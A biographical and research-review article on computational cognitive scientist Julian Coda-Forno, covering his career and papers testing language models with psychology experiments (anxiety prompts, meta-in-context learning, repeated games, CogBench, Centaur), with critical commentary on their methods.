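# Julian Coda-Forno: career and research on the behaviour of language models

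## Education and career, 2015 to 2026

Julian Coda-Forno is a computational cognitive scientist who builds computer models of how people think and learn. Coda-Forno is best known for testing large language models with the kinds of experiments that psychologists designed for people. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. On a personal homepage, under *About me*, Coda-Forno writes that the research aims to understand human cognition better through computational models of behaviour and to use the resulting insights in machine learning.

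### Manchester, London and Huawei

Coda-Forno came to psychology from engineering. The CV that Coda-Forno posted online, whose latest entries date from 2024, lists a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering from the University of Manchester (2015 to 2019, first-class honours). It also lists a twelve-month software engineering internship at Rolls-Royce in Birmingham during those years. The only earlier entry is a jury distinction in the 2014 French mathematics olympiad, in the Nice school district.

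Coda-Forno then took a master's degree in data science and machine learning at University College London in 2020 and 2021, finishing with a distinction (82.6%) and a place on the Dean's List, which the faculty of engineering reserves for its top 5%. Neil Burgess, of the university's Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience, and Zafeirios Fountas of Huawei supervised the thesis. Coda-Forno continued the project afterwards as a visiting research intern at Huawei in London for ten months.

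The project started from a weakness of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Such agents need far more practice than people do. One remedy is for the agent to learn a world model, a network that predicts what follows each action, so that it can practise on predictions as well as on the real task. DreamerV2, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2020, works this way. It compresses each video game screen into a short internal description, called a latent state, learns how one latent state leads to the next, and trains its choice of actions on imagined sequences. Early in training, however, the imagined sequences are poor, so practising on them helps little.

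To fill that gap, Coda-Forno, Yu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Episodic Memory to Improve World Models for Reinforcement Learning*, added an analogue of episodic memory, the ability to recall a single event. A neural network has to learn in small steps, because large ones overwrite what it has already learned. A memory store can keep an event after one occurrence. The team's module is a lookup table for each possible action, with a latent state as the key and the next latent state as the entry. (The paper's text describes the entry as the world model's own prediction. Its pseudocode seems to store the state that actually followed, which makes more sense, since a saved copy of a bad prediction would correct nothing.)

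During training on real play, the program compares its prediction of the next latent state with the estimate it forms after seeing the next screen. It measures the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and stores the 1% of transitions with the largest gap in the table.

Retrieval depends on uncertainty instead. Several networks make the same forecast, and the program treats their disagreement as a sign that none of them knows the answer. For the 5% most uncertain cases, a weighted average of the five nearest memories replaces the forecast. A memory with key $l_i$ gets a weight proportional to

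$$\frac{1}{\lVert l-l_i\rVert^2+\delta},$$

where $l$ is the current latent state and $\delta$ is a constant that prevents division by zero, so memories of similar situations count for more.

The table has limited room, and the rule for dropping memories is based on the forgetting curve from research on human memory. Each memory has a recall probability $R=e^{-t/S}$, which falls with time $t$. The stability $S$ is higher for events that were more surprising when stored, so they last longer, and each use of a memory resets $R$ to 1. A new memory replaces the one with the lowest $R$. Every 100 steps, the program also deletes the 0.1% of memories about which the networks have become most certain, and the ordinary world model handles those transitions again.

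The team ran DreamerV2 with and without the module on six Atari games, averaging scores over five random seeds. With the module, scores rose substantially on River Raid, HERO and Montezuma's Revenge, mostly early in training. The team reported no comparable gain on Asterix, Breakout or Fishing Derby. They described the three games that improved as demanding exploration and offering extremely sparse rewards. That is true of Montezuma's Revenge but hard to reconcile with River Raid, where a player scores by shooting targets almost from the start, so their explanation of where the module helps is less well supported than the gains themselves.

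In one example from Montezuma's Revenge, DreamerV2 with and without the memory module received five real frames and then predicted the next ten under the same sequence of actions. In plain DreamerV2's predicted frames, the character stayed stuck on a ladder. With the memory module, the character jumped and stayed closer to its position in the real game.

Coda-Forno and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, which seems right. They chose many settings by rule of thumb and lacked the computing power for ablation studies, which would remove one component at a time, so they left those to future work. Without them, readers can't tell whether the surprise rule, the forgetting curve or the deletion rule produced the gains. The module also requires a discrete set of actions, and searching the memory slows prediction. The paper appeared as a poster at a workshop on memory at NeurIPS 2022,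 one of the main machine learning conferences. In an older CV, Coda-Forno reported creating the memory module, integrating it into DreamerV2 and testing it on the Atari games.

### The doctorate

By the time of the workshop, Coda-Forno had moved to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen to begin a doctorate under Eric Schulz. Jane X. Wang of Google DeepMind became his second supervisor through the doctoral programme of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. The 2022 paper's case for episodic memory already rested partly on a 2019 review, *Reinforcement learning, fast and slow*, by Matthew Botvinick, Wang and others.

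The stated title of the doctoral project is "Cognitive Models of Deep Meta-Reinforcement Learning". Meta-learning means learning from many tasks how to learn a new one faster. The standard illustration is the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, in which a participant repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Suppose the left machine gave 6 points on each of two tries and the right one gave 5 points on its only try. The participant can exploit what they know by choosing left, or explore by choosing right, which risks losing a few points but may reveal a better option.

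A researcher can train a neural network on thousands of bandit tasks, in which it repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose payouts differ from task to task. Training slowly adjusts the network's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, to increase its total reward across tasks. The researcher then freezes the weights and presents a new pair of machines. The network still shifts towards the better one within a few choices, because its internal activity retains information about the earlier choices and rewards. The slow training has in effect produced a second, faster way of learning within each task. This interests cognitive scientists because people also seem to approach new problems with learning habits shaped by earlier ones.

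Language models do something similar, called in-context learning, without being trained on bandit tasks. They learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. If a prompt contains several pairs of numbers that follow a rule, a capable model will often complete the next pair correctly, but it starts afresh once the prompt is gone. Because of this resemblance, experiments on language models fit a doctorate on meta-reinforcement learning better than its title suggests.

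Coda-Forno writes on the homepage that the doctorate had so far explored how language models behave, in order to see later how they could give reinforcement learning agents human-like priors. Priors are the expectations a learner brings to a task before seeing any evidence. In 2023, Coda-Forno supervised a master's thesis in that direction by Natalia Scharfenberg of Osnabrück University, on using language models' internal representations for reinforcement learning. The papers Coda-Forno has led since then have been about language models themselves.

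Coda-Forno attended MIT's summer course Brains, Minds and Machines in Woods Hole in August 2023 and reviewed papers for NeurIPS that year. In April 2024, Harvard's Efficient-ML seminar series invited Coda-Forno as its "rising star speaker" to give a tutorial on meta-learning in deep neural networks.

### Schulz's group and its collaborators

Schulz trained as a psychologist and took further degrees in cognitive science, statistics and computer science. Helmholtz Munich's *Dr. Eric Schulz* profile lists a 2017 doctorate from University College London on how people generalise, two years at Harvard with Sam Gershman and Josh Tenenbaum, and then a Max Planck research group in Tübingen, Computational Principles of Intelligence, from 2019 to 2023. The group built computational models of human intelligence. In December 2023 Schulz moved to Helmholtz Munich, a German health research centre, and now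 directs its Institute for Human-Centered AI.

According to Helmholtz Munich's *Computational Health Center* page, the institute's members use machine learning to analyse how people behave in rich, interactive environments, and cognitive experiments to study machine intelligence. Schulz calls the latter "machine psychology", and most of Coda-Forno's papers are in this area.

Coda-Forno also moved to Munich, as did several colleagues. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Computational Principles of Intelligence Alumni* page lists Coda-Forno alongside Marcel Binz, Elif Akata and Akshay Jagadish, all of whom later gave Helmholtz Munich as their affiliation. Binz is Coda-Forno's closest collaborator apart from the supervisors. According to the Helmholtz Association's *Marcel Binz* profile, Binz received a doctorate from Marburg in 2021 and has worked since 2023 at the Munich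 institute, where Binz is a postdoctoral researcher. Binz co-wrote four of the six papers in Coda-Forno's 2024 CV. Binz also led work on Centaur, a language model that the group trained to predict people's choices in experiments, and Coda-Forno was one of the many co-authors.

Two of Coda-Forno's collaborators share the surname Akata. The older CV names Zeynep Akata, a professor with posts at Helmholtz and the Technical University of Munich, as a collaborator on the doctorate. In *Publications*, Coda-Forno lists Zeynep Akata as a co-author of two papers from 2023, one on anxiety-inducing prompts and one on in-context learning. Elif Akata belonged to Schulz's Tübingen group and was first author of another 2023 paper, in which language models played repeated games. Coda-Forno was its third author.

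The older CV lists Botvinick, then at Google DeepMind, as the other doctoral collaborator, but Botvinick's documented part is limited to co-writing the in-context learning paper. Wang also co-wrote that paper, followed by CogBench, a 2024 set of psychological tests for language models, and a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind. Wang's involvement therefore spans most of the doctorate, while Botvinick and Zeynep Akata appear only near its beginning.

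### Which model to test

The result of a psychological experiment on a language model can depend on which version of the model is used. Developers train these models in stages, which Binz, Elif Akata and colleagues (2026) describe in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* using terms that apply to all the work discussed here. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. The resulting model is called a base model. It may answer a question, but it may just as well continue with more questions, since both are plausible ways for a text to go on.

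Post-training is further training that adapts a base model to more specific uses. Instruction-tuning teaches the model to follow a user's requests, reasoning training rewards correct answers that come with step-by-step working, and vision training extends the model to images. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. The reward in RLHF comes from human judgement, unlike an Atari agent's reward, which comes from the game score.

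The assistants that most people use have all been through post-training, so when a psychologist finds a bias or habit in an experiment, it might come from the original training text, the raters' preferences, or both. Words such as "choice" and "learning" in these studies also call for caution, because they describe a model's outputs and leave open what produces them.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and the latest affiliation

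Two later papers record stays in industry. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came out of an internship at Meta, according to a footnote. Of its nine authors, all but Coda-Forno and Schulz worked at Meta. The project examined whether a language model reasons better when a second network sends it internal vectors.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines why language models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to retrieve it in the other. According to the paper, Coda-Forno did the work as a student researcher at Google DeepMind. Neither paper gives dates for the stay. The 2024 CV lists neither paper, so work on both probably began after it, and must have begun before they were first released, in October 2025 and April 2026.

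Coda-Forno's listed university has also changed. The CV lists Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), whereas the papers from 2025 and 2026 list the Technical University of Munich. This is relevant to the doctorate because universities award German doctorates, and Helmholtz Munich is a research centre. Schulz is now a professor of machine psychology at the Technical University, which probably explains the change.

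The last documented affiliation dates from May 2026, when Binz and colleagues listed Coda-Forno under Helmholtz Munich and the Technical University of Munich, without a job title. The homepage still describes Coda-Forno as a doctoral student, but its news stops in April 2024. The CV dates the doctorate to 2022–2026, but the end date was a forecast when Coda-Forno wrote it. The bibliography site csauthors.net, on its page *Julian Coda-Forno*, lists at least 13 papers from 2023 to May 2026 but no doctoral thesis, although it has a category for them. Coda-Forno was therefore most likely still a doctoral researcher in Schulz's institute in the spring of 2026, and it is unclear whether the defence has since taken place.

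## 2023: psychological experiments on language models

In 2023, the first full year of the doctorate, Coda-Forno co-wrote three papers that tested language models with the kinds of experiments psychologists run on people. Coda-Forno led the paper on meta-in-context learning and shared first authorship of the anxiety paper with Kristin Witte. Elif Akata led the paper on repeated games. Most of the experiments used versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced these, so many of the scores are now of historical interest.

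### Anxiety

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues first posted the anxiety study in April 2023 as *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*. They tested one model, GPT-3.5. It scored higher than people on an anxiety questionnaire, and its scores changed when the team put emotional text before the questions. They also reported that, after anxiety-inducing text, the model explored more in a bandit task and gave more biased answers in a test of social bias.

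A later revision, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, covers twelve models and makes a narrower claim. It drops the bandit task without explaining why in the main text. The exploration result may not have held up in other models, or Coda-Forno and his co-authors may just have wanted a tighter paper. Either way, it is hard to rely much on that result now. The human evidence is also mixed. The revision cites one study that links bodily anxiety to less exploration and another, led by Witte, that links worry to more.

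The questionnaire has 21 statements, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", with four possible answers from "almost never" to "almost always". The team submitted each statement in its own prompt. Because the order of the options can affect a language model's answers, the team tested all 24 orders. They also repeated everything with reworded statements. They kept a model only if its average score had a variance below 0.4 across the orders and its answers to the original and reworded statements had a correlation above 0.5.

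Six of the twelve models passed: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1, Google's PaLM 2 and the open model Falcon-40b-instruct. GPT-4 had a variance of 0.035 and a correlation of 0.78. Claude 2 was almost as steady across orders but failed because its correlation was only 0.11, so evidently not every capable model had a stable anxiety score.

In the abstract, Coda-Forno and his colleagues describe the six models' scores as comparable to people's. That is generous, because GPT-3 and Falcon scored significantly higher than the human sample and PaLM 2 scored significantly lower. The other three did not differ significantly from it, including GPT-3.5, which had scored above people in the paper's first version. GPT-3 and Falcon were the only two models without RLHF, and the researchers suggest that RLHF may lower the scores. That is possible, but these two models also differed from the other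 four in many other ways.

To induce anxiety, the team had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write passages of about 100 words on something that made them feel anxious. For comparison, the same models wrote neutral passages about a fact they knew, such as how Ruth Wakefield invented the chocolate chip cookie. All six models scored higher on the questionnaire after an anxious passage than after a neutral one. Four also scored higher than they did with no passage. The exceptions were again GPT-3 and Falcon, which already averaged above 3 on the four-point scale.

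The bias test consists of questions that the text doesn't answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. The team asked 30 questions in each of five categories (age, gender, nationality, socio-economic status, and race or ethnicity), with 40 anxious passages of varying strength and the neutral passages.

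They then fitted a regression that predicts the log-odds of a biased answer from the kind of passage and the questionnaire score that the passage had produced in the same model. Relative to no passage, the coefficient was 0.62 for anxious passages and 0.71 for neutral ones, each roughly doubling the odds of a biased answer. At equal questionnaire scores, neutral passages such as the cookie story therefore increased bias about as much as anxious ones. The coefficient for the score, which captures the added effect of anxiety, was 0.08 (p = 0.02), or about 8% higher odds per unit. By these estimates, almost any added text made the answers more biased, and more anxious text made them slightly more so. They advise against putting lengthy text before a question.

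Another problem with the measure is that an answer counts as biased if the model names either person, even the one the stereotype would not suggest. The test therefore partly measures how often a model guesses, and a long passage of any kind might make it guess more often.

The link with the score was also absent in two of the six models, GPT-4 and Claude 1, which gave less than half as many biased answers as the others. OpenAI has acknowledged that the bias test got into GPT-4's training data by accident, and the researchers suspected the same of Claude 1. They concluded that psychologists need tests that generate new questions each time, and cited CogBench as an example.

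A questionnaire score is not a feeling, but this is mostly not a problem for the study, because Coda-Forno and his co-authors used the score to check whether a passage had created an anxious context. The wording is a bigger problem than the design, since "anxiety in language models" suggests that the models have feelings, which the data can't show. A model that continues text is likely to agree with "I am tense" straight after a frightening first-person story, whether or not it feels anything.

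In a 2025 follow-up, *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues write that they use "state anxiety" metaphorically, for GPT-4's answers on scales designed for people. Eric Schulz was a co-author, but Coda-Forno was not. The study used a different questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80, on which a score of up to 37 means little or no anxiety in a person and 45 or more means high anxiety. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no added text and 67.8 after accounts of traumatic events, each about 300 words long, ranging from 61.6 for a road accident to 77.2 for a military story. When a mindfulness exercise followed the traumatic account, the average dropped to 44.4. The exercise that GPT-4 had written for chatbots lowered it most, to 35.6.

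Ben-Zion and colleagues hoped that relaxation text would also reduce bias, but they measured only questionnaire scores. The earlier study gives some reason for doubt, because GPT-4 was one of the two models whose biased answers did not increase with the score.

### Meta-in-context learning

The paper that Coda-Forno led alone is closer to the doctorate's official subject. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues asked whether in-context learning improves with practice. A person in a psychological experiment usually solves many similar problems in a row, whereas researchers tend to give a language model each problem in a fresh prompt. If earlier problems help the model with later ones, using fresh prompts puts it at an unfair disadvantage.

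Here is an illustration, adapted from the paper's own. In the first task the prompt gives three points, (1, 2), (3, 6) and (4, 8), which lie on the line $y=2x$. In the second it gives (1, 1), (2, 3) and (5, 9), which lie on $y=2x-1$. The third task gives only the point (0, 1) and asks for $y$ at $x=2$. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a learner who starts here can only guess. A learner who has noticed that both earlier lines had slope 2 can assume the same slope again. With an expected slope $a$ and one known point $(x_1,y_1)$, the prediction is

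$$\hat{y}=y_1+a(x-x_1),$$

which gives $1+2\times 2=5$. Ordinary in-context learning is the improvement from point to point within one task. The improvement from one task to the next is what the authors call meta-in-context learning. Unlike conventional meta-learning, neither changes the model's weights.

The experiment gave GPT-3 up to five tasks of five points each. In preliminary runs, the model had tended to predict rising lines with positive values, so the team chose lines that contradicted this, with slopes around −2 and intercepts around −100. Over 100 simulations, the prediction error fell with each additional point (regression coefficient −30.6) and each additional task (−13.3).

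The team also had GPT-3 predict $y$ for 20 values of $x$ before it saw any data from a new task, which is a fairly direct way to measure its prior. The predicted lines sloped upwards at first. After two tasks they sloped downwards, and after three their intercepts had moved towards −100. This is probably the best evidence in the paper because it shows how the prior changed.

In the NeurIPS version, however, Coda-Forno and colleagues report that smaller GPT-3 models, Falcon-40b and the Llama 2 models did not show the effect on these lines. Of the open models, only MosaicML's mpt-30b did. They suggest that training on longer prompts may matter, but call this speculative.

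In the bandit experiment, GPT-3 visited five casinos, each with a new pair of slot machines, and made ten choices in each. The team measured regret, the points a player loses by not choosing the better machine. In the first casino, GPT-3 did worse than a simple rule that always picks the machine with the higher estimated payout. After four casinos, it matched that rule and came close to a stronger one that gives a bonus to machines with uncertain payouts. The improvement across casinos was small, with a coefficient of −0.031, compared with −0.221 across choices within a casino.

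GPT-3's expectations changed much more. Its estimates of a machine's reward averaged 545 points before the first casino and 6.5 by the end. The paper describes this as a close match to the true distribution, but the true average was 0, so "far closer than before" would be fairer.

They also examined how GPT-3 chose, using a method from Sam Gershman's research on people:

$$P(\text{first machine})=\Phi\!\left(w_1V+w_2RU+w_3\frac{V}{TU}\right).$$

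$V$ is the difference between the two machines' estimated payouts, $RU$ is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and $TU$ is their total uncertainty. $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability. A player who exploits has a large $w_1$, and one who deliberately tries the less familiar machine has a positive $w_2$. GPT-3's $w_1$ was positive (0.307) and grew from casino to casino. Its $w_2$ was negative (−0.160) and became only slightly less so, which means it kept avoiding the less familiar machine. GPT-3 improved mainly by exploiting more consistently.

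For a more realistic test, the team took 42 real datasets, reduced each to five input variables, and scaled all the numbers to between −1 and 1. Each prompt again contained five tasks with five examples each. After seeing the earlier tasks in the prompt, GPT-3 predicted about as well as Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, and slightly worse than a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Most of the gain from earlier tasks came in the first prediction on a new dataset, before the model had seen any example from it. The team attributes this to GPT-3 having learned from the earlier tasks that the answers stay between −1 and 1. Predictions also improved when the new data resembled the earlier data, which suggests that the model had learned more than the range.

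GPT-4 came out while the simulations were running. It showed the same effect on the real-world test, but did slightly worse than GPT-3 both before and after the earlier tasks. One reason may be that when asked for a number without any examples, it sometimes replied that no prediction was possible. That was a sensible answer, but Coda-Forno and colleagues had to add an instruction to make it guess.

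A final experiment used science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. When GPT-3 had no worked examples from the subject being tested, examples from other subjects raised its accuracy to 55.1%, which the researchers reported as a gain of 22.4%. They interpreted this as a transfer of knowledge between subjects. The examples could equally have taught the model the format of the exam, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

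### Repeated games

The third paper studied pairs of players rather than single players. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play against each other and against simple fixed strategies. (Lion Schulz is the second author and Eric Schulz the last.) For the version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) added Claude 2, Llama 2 and an experiment with 195 people.

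In each game, two players choose at the same time between two options, and a table sets the points for each combination. The team wrote the table out as rules, labelled the options with neutral letters, and asked each model to answer with one letter. They repeated this for ten rounds, adding both players' choices and scores to the prompt after each round. Across 144 such games, GPT-4 earned 85% of the points it could have earned if both players had chosen in its favour, the best result of the five models. It scored 99% in games where both players want the same outcome and 87% in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 80% in games where players have to match but prefer different options.

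In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after a single defection it never cooperated again, even against a program that defected only in the first round. By these payoffs, GPT-4 ends that ten-round game with 90 points and its partner with 10. If GPT-4 had gone back to cooperating at once, it would have scored 72 and its partner 82. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4's behaviour unforgiving and selfish. They accept that defection is the standard game-theoretic solution when both players know the number of rounds, so the result shows that GPT-4 did not give weight to the joint score, not that it played badly. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating, as people tend to do.

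GPT-4 failed more clearly in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often end up taking turns. Against a program that took turns, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two met in only half the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points this way and would have earned 85 by taking turns.

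When asked to predict the other player's moves, GPT-4 got the alternation right from the fifth round, or from the third when the prompt presented it as an outside observer. But it didn't act on its predictions. It began to take turns, from the fifth round, when it was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a technique called social chain-of-thought prompting. Rewording the rules or changing the cover story made no difference.

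The 195 human players each played both games for ten rounds. They knew that the opponent might be a person or a program, but it was always GPT-4, with the extra prediction step for one group and without it for the other. In the Battle of the Sexes, the prediction step led to more successful coordination and higher scores for the human players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it slightly increased mutual cooperation and left their scores about the same (p = 0.64). People who faced the version with the prediction step were also more likely to think they had played a person. (The printed confidence interval for that last result, 0.05 to 0.42, doesn't contain the estimate of 0.54 and is identical to the interval for mutual cooperation, so it is probably a copying error.)

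These findings may not hold for later models, at least on cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models and found cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates were more closely related to which company made the model than to its size. Over successive generations, the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

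Some of the newer models also changed their play in the last round, which GPT-4 had not done. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then never in round ten. But GPT-4 was not the only model to react quickly to betrayal. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in the set, cooperated only 4.5% of the time directly after an opponent defected.

More reasoning doesn't always make a model a better partner either. Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without reasoning training in six economic games and found that the reasoning models cooperated less and were less likely to enforce norms of cooperation. The prediction step that helped GPT-4 also made it write out some reasoning, but about the other player, which may be why it helped.

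## 2024 to 2026: how closely language models match people

The 2023 papers tested too few models to show much about which kinds behave most like people. Coda-Forno's next project focused on that comparison.

### CogBench

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, report only how many answers a model gets right. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) argued that such scores reveal little about how a model solves a problem and easily become training targets. They took seven cognitive psychology experiments already validated on people, converted them into text and derived ten behavioural metrics, which describe how a participant solves a task rather than how well. For six of the seven, a program generates new problems for each run, so a model can't have memorised the answers, as GPT-4 may have done with the bias test in the anxiety study.

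| Experiment | What the participant does | Behavioural metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Estimates which of two urns a ball came from | Weight given to prior odds; weight given to new evidence |
| Horizon task | Chooses between two slot machines, once or six times | Directed exploration; random exploration |
| Restless bandit | Chooses between two machines that swap payouts every 18 to 22 rounds, and rates each choice | Metacognition (whether confidence matches accuracy) |
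| Instrumental learning | Plays four pairs of slot machines in mixed order | Learning rate; optimism bias (learning more from good surprises than bad ones) |
| Two-step task | Picks a spaceship to a planet, then an alien to trade with | Model-basedness (planning with knowledge of where each choice leads) |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between money now and money later | Preference for the earlier sum |
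| Balloon task | Pumps up a balloon for points, which are lost if it bursts | Risk-taking |

The horizon task shows why the team wanted both kinds of measure. Suppose machine F has paid $34, $30 and $32, and machine J has paid $29 once. A participant with one choice left should pick F, because they would have no chance to use anything they learned about J. With six choices left, trying J makes more sense, because if it turns out to be better, they can pick it five more times.

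The analysis looks at the first free choice and fits a regression with the terms

$$\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\beta_3x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is the difference between the machines' payouts so far and $x_2$ records whether one or six choices remain. In games like this one, where the participant has seen one machine three times and the other once, $\beta_2$ measures directed exploration, the tendency to try the less familiar machine when there is time to use the result. In other games the participant has seen each machine twice. There, $\beta_3$ measures random exploration, by showing whether payouts matter less to the choice when more rounds remain. People do both.

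The paper discusses seven well-known models in detail. All except Google's PaLM 2 earned more than people on the horizon task, yet they explored very little. The chat version of LLaMA 2 was an exception, with more random exploration than people. The models did well mainly by staying with the machine that had paid more, much as GPT-3 had in the casino experiment of 2023. In such a short game, exploring often loses more reward than it gains, so a high score is poor evidence that a model learns as people do.

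In the balloon task, LLaMA 2 and its chat version scored the same but took opposite approaches to risk. Their scores could match because a player earns nothing either by never pumping or by pumping until every balloon bursts. All seven models were near one of these extremes.

GPT-4 and Claude 1 reached human level on five of the six tasks that had a separate score, but none of the seven models behaved like people on most of the ten metrics. In the urn task, for example, people underweight the prior odds and the new evidence about equally. All seven models relied far more on the prior odds.

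Coda-Forno and colleagues also suggested that high scores are associated with model-based planning, but this is less convincing. In the two-step task, a spaceship reaches the intended planet only 70% of the time. If a player sets off for planet Y, lands on X by accident and finds treasure there, a model-based player will next choose the ship to X. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose the ship to Y again. GPT-4 was more model-based than people. However, according to the paper's appendix, both strategies earn the same on average in this design, so a player's score doesn't show which one they used.

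### What made a model more human-like

The February 2024 preprint covers 35 models. That July, Coda-Forno and colleagues published a version covering 40 models at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The main conclusions are the same, though the exact figures may have changed.

In the preprint, the team treated the ten metrics as coordinates and measured each model's straight-line distance from the average person. Models trained with RLHF were 11.7% closer on average. They looked roughly twice as close on a plot made with UMAP, a method that compresses the ten numbers into two. The 11.7% figure is more reliable because UMAP distorts distances, and the team acknowledged that it is mainly for visualisation.

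Even that figure compares groups that differ in more than RLHF. The models with RLHF included GPT-4 and PaLM 2, two large commercial systems. Of the 24 models listed without RLHF, 18 were versions of LLaMA 2, many differing only in the prompt length they had been adapted to handle. Some of the gap may therefore come from size or training data.

For other questions, the team used a multilevel regression, which accounts for some models being modified copies of others. RLHF was associated with better metacognition (coefficient 0.461). Having more parameters was associated with higher scores (0.277) and more model-based planning (0.481). Neither the amount of training data nor extra training on code made a clear difference. The sizes of some commercial models were estimates, including 1,760 billion parameters for GPT-4.

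Open models took fewer risks than commercial ones (−0.612). The team had expected commercial models to be more cautious, because companies often add hidden instructions to prompts. Many models either always or never pumped the balloon, so the difference may reflect which extreme a model fell into more than anything like a human attitude to risk.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried two additions to the prompt on five models. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model to work through a problem in small steps, while take-a-step-back prompting instructs it to identify the general principles first. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy in the urn task by 9.0%, compared with 3.1% for stepping back. Stepping back had the larger effect on model-based planning, raising it by 118.6%, compared with 64.6% for chain-of-thought. They call this an initial observation. Some models ignored the length limit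 or gave chaotic answers when allowed to write more than one word.

The most important limitation they mention is that it was unclear what the metrics mean for language models. In people, the balloon task correlates with real-world risk-taking, but nobody had shown that a language model's result predicts what it does elsewhere. They also wanted a wider range of tasks and more openness from companies about their models.

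Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), including Schulz, ran a much larger comparison in *COGGYM*, testing 50 models on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning, some with images and video. They criticise earlier collections, including CogBench, for covering only text tasks on a handful of topics and needing a lot of manual work. Among open models, larger ones matched people's average answers better, but newer ones were not consistently closer after accounting for size. On text tasks, the best model's answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers. Two halves of the human sample agreed more closely, at 93%.

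### Realistic tasks for learning categories

Coda-Forno was also second author of *Ecologically rational meta-learned inference explains human category learning*, an ICML 2024 paper led by Akshay Jagadish about how people learn to sort things into groups. The researchers used a language model to generate many realistic sorting tasks, trained a separate network on them by meta-learning, and compared the network's behaviour with people's. Follow-ups appeared in 2025.

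"Ecologically rational" means well suited to the learner's environment. If a network trained only on realistic tasks sorts new objects as people do, then some odd human habits may be sensible adaptations to everyday problems. The argument depends on how closely the generated tasks resemble the ones people face. The work is close to the aim Coda-Forno states on the homepage, because the language model gives another learner expectations about the world.

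### Centaur

CogBench tested models as their developers had released them, but for Centaur the group trained a model to be more like people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. Each entry is a written transcript of one person's whole session. The paper appeared in *Nature*, and Coda-Forno was one of its 40 authors.

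The team started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and left its weights unchanged. They added components equal to 0.15% of the model's parameters and trained them to predict people's responses but not the surrounding instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

To test Centaur, the researchers held back 10% of the participants in each experiment and measured how much probability the model gave to the choices these people made. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.44, against 0.58 for plain Llama and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

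Centaur also did better than plain Llama on material it had not been trained on, including a two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships, a three-armed bandit and a set of logic problems. It was also closer to people on CogBench's ten metrics. When it played the horizon task by itself, it showed about as much directed exploration as people do. This is a real change from the models in CogBench, but it is less surprising given that Centaur's training data, Psych-101, includes the horizon task.

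Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Centaur's performance impressed Russ Poldrack of Stanford and Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University, but not Olivia Guest of Radboud University. Guest called prediction "a red herring" in this context, because the team had built Centaur without a theory of cognition.

Several papers develop that objection. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, that it proposes no mechanism, and that the same method could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same outputs, so matching human outputs can't show whether Centaur works like a mind.

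The *Nature* paper contains a partial answer. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts, some of whom were more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, propose a rule to explain the choices, and then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. After the team changed the rule to allow for this, it fitted the data about as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand. Centaur did not explain the choices itself, but it helped the researchers find a better explanation. That is a good reason to want such a model, though one example doesn't show how often this will work.

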